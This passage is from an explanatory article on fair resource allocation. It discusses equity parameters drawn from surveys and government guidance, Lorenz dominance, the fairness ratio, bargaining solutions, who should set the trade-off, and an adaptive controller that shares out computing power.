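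Raising even the repaired Δ does not move the solution smoothly along a frontier. The average was 5.94 QALYs at Δ = 14 but 6.31 at Δ = 16. Chen and Hooker judge that the solutions at the higher Δ values are better on both efficiency and equity, so a planner can discard the solutions at the Δ values just below them.

The same happened when they assigned 50 neighbourhoods to disaster shelters, with utility measured as the negative of the distance people would have to travel. In one of the two test problems, average utility improved again at a Δ of about 30, so the solutions for Δ between 23 and 30 were not worth considering. The most remote neighbourhoods soon stopped gaining because no possible shelter was near them. Several other disadvantaged neighbourhoods did gain as Δ rose, and a rule that considers only the worst-off could have missed those gains.

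### Values from surveys and governments

A planner who doesn't want to rely on personal judgement can ask the public. In a study published in 2017, Matthew Robson and colleagues surveyed 246 people in England about health programmes that would help richer and poorer groups to different degrees. The median answer implied an Atkinson parameter of 10.95. At the levels of health in England, this meant valuing a health gain for the poorest fifth of people six to seven times as highly as the same gain for the richest fifth.

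A parameter of almost 11 is less extreme than it sounds because it applies to small ratios. If one group can expect 1.19 times as many healthy years as another, the relative weight is $1.19^{10.95} \approx 6.7$. The same parameter would give a weight of almost 2,000 if it were applied to two people, one of whom earns twice as much as the other. A value from a health survey is therefore no guide to dividing money, even though both problems use the same formula.

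For income, official values are much lower. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, which guides the appraisal of public projects, uses a parameter of 1.3. A pound for a household on half the median income then counts as 2.46 pounds, and a pound for one on twice the median counts as 0.41 pounds. The figure draws on research by Richard Layard and colleagues, who used happiness surveys to estimate how quickly the benefit of extra income declines as people get richer.

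In the United States, the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, allowed agencies to use similar weights with a parameter of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one, which has no such formula and calls for agencies to describe distributional effects separately.

Official values make decisions consistent across departments and let critics check whether an analyst has followed them. But as the American case shows, a change of government may end that consistency. The income weights also only convert money into well-being, so maximising the weighted sum still maximises total well-being, with no preference for how equally it is shared. If an allocation problem already measures utility as well-being, applying the weights counts the declining benefit of income twice.

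Survey answers also depend on how the question is posed. Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo found that people in Finland seemed much less averse to inequality when asked about a leaky transfer, in which some of the money is lost, than when asked to choose between wage distributions. A planner who uses survey values should therefore look for questions that resemble the actual decision, and test whether the chosen allocation changes across the range of answers.

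### Choosing without a weight

Lorenz dominance ranks some pairs of allocations without any parameter. For each allocation, we sort the utilities from lowest to highest and add them up one at a time. One allocation Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals are at least as high at every step and higher at one or more. This means that for every $k$, the $k$ worst-off people have at least as much total utility under the dominating allocation.

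This test is appealing because it summarises many opinions. *Fair welfare maximization* (Goel, Meyerson and Weber, 2009) draws on a classical theorem that if one allocation passes the test against another, every symmetric, increasing and concave welfare function ranks it at least as high. Such functions treat people alike, rise when anyone gains, and never fall when a transfer narrows the gap between a richer and a poorer person. The α-fair functions are examples. Levelling down always fails the test, because taking utility from someone lowers at least one running total.

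Bederina, Chaabane and Lust, in *Generating Fair Solutions of Minimal Cost*, apply the test to an example with four people who each receive one of four items. Of the 24 possible assignments, eight are Pareto-optimal and only three of those survive Lorenz dominance:

| Utilities | Running totals from the worst-off | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 7, 6) | 4, 9, 15, 22 | 18 |
| (8, 8, 7, 1) | 1, 8, 16, 24 | 17 |
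| (8, 5, 7, 3) | 3, 8, 15, 23 | 16 |

The test eliminated (2, 8, 7, 6), for example, because its running totals of 2, 8, 15 and 23 are never higher than those of the third assignment, and the first is lower. The test does not rank the remaining three: one is best for the worst-off person, one has the highest total utility, and one is a compromise. Bederina and colleagues select the compromise using a separate criterion, the cost of delivering the items. Minimising cost alone would have given a cost of 12 but utilities of only (1, 5, 4, 3).

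In the two-group example, the Lorenz dominance test eliminates only the divisions in which B ends up ahead. Every step from equality towards "everything to A" lowers the smaller utility and raises the total, so no division in that range dominates another. The planner therefore still has to choose from the entire frontier of total and gap.

Majorisation, a stricter version of this test, compares only allocations with the same total. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show a drawback of equality that a frontier of expected totals leaves out. Suppose a city can divide two units of earthquake protection among three buildings, and a building's share is its chance of surviving. If the city fully protects two buildings, exactly one collapses. If it gives each building two-thirds of a unit, the expected number of collapses is still one, but the actual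 number depends on whether the buildings tend to fail together. If they always do, there is a one-third chance that all three collapse. The paper proves that in this model, a more equal division always brings more uncertainty about the total loss when nobody knows how the individual risks are related.

Goel and colleagues propose a number, the fairness ratio, to choose among allocations that Lorenz dominance cannot rank. For each $k$, let $P_k(u)$ be the combined utility of the $k$ worst-off people, and $P_k^*$ the largest value it could take under any feasible allocation. The fairness ratio is the smallest of the fractions that the allocation achieves:

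$$\varphi(u) = \min_k \frac{P_k(u)}{P_k^*}.$$

If the ratio is 0.8, for example, the allocation achieves at least 80% of the highest possible welfare under every welfare function covered by the theorem, as long as the function is zero at the starting point. A planner who doesn't know which function is right can therefore limit the possible loss of welfare.

In the two-group example, the smaller utility can be at most 6.67 and the total at most 20. If A gets $x$ units and is ahead, the smaller utility and the total are $(10-x)/6.67$ and $(10+x)/20$ of these maximums. The two fractions are equal at $x = 5$, so the best allocation gives utilities of (10, 5) and a fairness ratio of 0.75. Equalizing the utilities gives a ratio of 0.67, because the total is only two-thirds of its maximum, and giving everything to A gives a ratio of 0.

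This choice still involves a value judgement. With two groups, using the ratio means aiming for the same percentage shortfall from the best total and from the best minimum. A planner with good reasons to reject one of these aims still gets a compromise between them. The result also depends on what people already have. When Goel and colleagues divided a unit of food between two people, the one who benefited less per unit received 64% of the food if both started with nothing, but only 53% if each already had a unit. They regard this as a strength because small differences matter more to people close to starvation.

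The best fairness ratio may also allow more than one allocation. In one example with four people, two share a total utility of 2, and the best ratio allows any split between (1, 1) and (0.83, 1.17), so the planner needs another reason to prefer the equal split.

Another rule without a weight, the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the two-group example, this is again (10, 5), half of each group's maximum. It agrees with the fairness ratio there only because the frontier is straight. The two differ in the food example, where the bargaining solution divides the unit evenly. In a case that Chen and Hooker describe, the rule fails badly because one party can gain only when nobody else does. Equal fractions then leave everyone at the starting point, however much the others could have gained.

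### Who should choose

Each of these methods gives someone control over the result, and researchers disagree about who should have it. Gupta and colleagues want the people affected to see the whole frontier before anyone chooses. In their "first-see-then-design" approach, analysts estimate the utilities of the decision-maker and the people subject to its decisions, compute the trade-offs under several ideas of fairness, and let the stakeholders pick a policy together. They argue mainly that the loss from imposing fairness is hard to foresee. In their lending example, the loss was small when fairness meant helping the worse-off group and large when it meant closing the gap. A regulator who fixed a rule in advance might not have known which to expect.

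Rahmattalabi and colleagues also want to leave the parameter to the user, who can compare outcomes without understanding the mathematics. But comparing outcomes doesn't settle disagreements, since a lender and its applicants can prefer opposite ends of the same frontier. The choice then depends on who has more negotiating power.

The menu also reflects choices the analyst has already made. Chen and Hooker, in their work on mortgage decisions, note that the stakeholders might include the applicants, the bank, its shareholders and the wider community, but they count only the applicants for simplicity. A frontier that included the bank's losses could look quite different. If stakeholders first see the curve when it is finished, they have no say in whose utility it measures.

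The reason to fix a parameter in advance is that people who know how it will affect them will argue for the value that suits them. The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. A regulator can approximate this by agreeing on α with the airlines before anyone knows which of them the next storm will hit. Official income weights serve a similar purpose because departments cannot adjust them to favour a particular project.

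A fixed weight on the gap sets the most efficiency the planner will give up for each unit of reduction in the gap, but the remaining gap varies from case to case. Choosing a point from each new curve to meet a fixed limit on the gap keeps the gap similar, but the efficiency lost may be trivial one day and enormous the next. Planners who make the same decision repeatedly could combine the two approaches by showing stakeholders the curves from a range of past cases, agreeing on how much efficiency to give up per unit of reduction, and applying that rate to new cases.

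Park and Kim argue that systems that share out computing power should adjust the balance while they run, rather than leave it as an outside choice. In their method, user $i$ has a contribution score $z_i$ and receives a share proportional to $e^{b z_i}$. A larger $b$ concentrates the resource on users with high scores, and $b = 0$ gives everyone an equal share. At regular intervals, a controller measures the largest user's recent share and lowers $b$ if this share is above a target, or raises it if the share is below. A hard cap also limits what any one user can receive.

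Park and Kim simulated 1,000 users with surges in demand, a loss of capacity and an attempt by one user to take over the system. With the controller, the largest share exceeded its target only 1.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% for a system that always served the highest score first. Both completed about 3.23 jobs per step, but the controller raised the average delay from 41 to 66 steps. They acknowledge that the simulations are stylised and that they did not compare the controller with established fair methods, such as max-min or proportional fairness.

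The proposal automates less of the choice than it appears to. The operator still sets a policy weight between efficiency and fairness, which determines the target for the largest share. In the simulation, that weight changed only when the researchers had scheduled it to. The controller automates only the work of reaching the target as conditions vary, which is useful in a system that reallocates resources constantly.

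To help operators choose, Park and Kim identify a "stability corridor", a range of settings that keep the combined loss of efficiency and fairness close to its minimum. Small errors in the settings within this range add little to the loss, but the allocations can still be quite different. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1 in the two-group example, the best gap is 6.67 and the score is 14.44. Gaps of 5 and 8.33 both score 14.38, less than half a percent lower, but group B gets 5 points when the gap is 5 and only 3.89 when it is 8.33.
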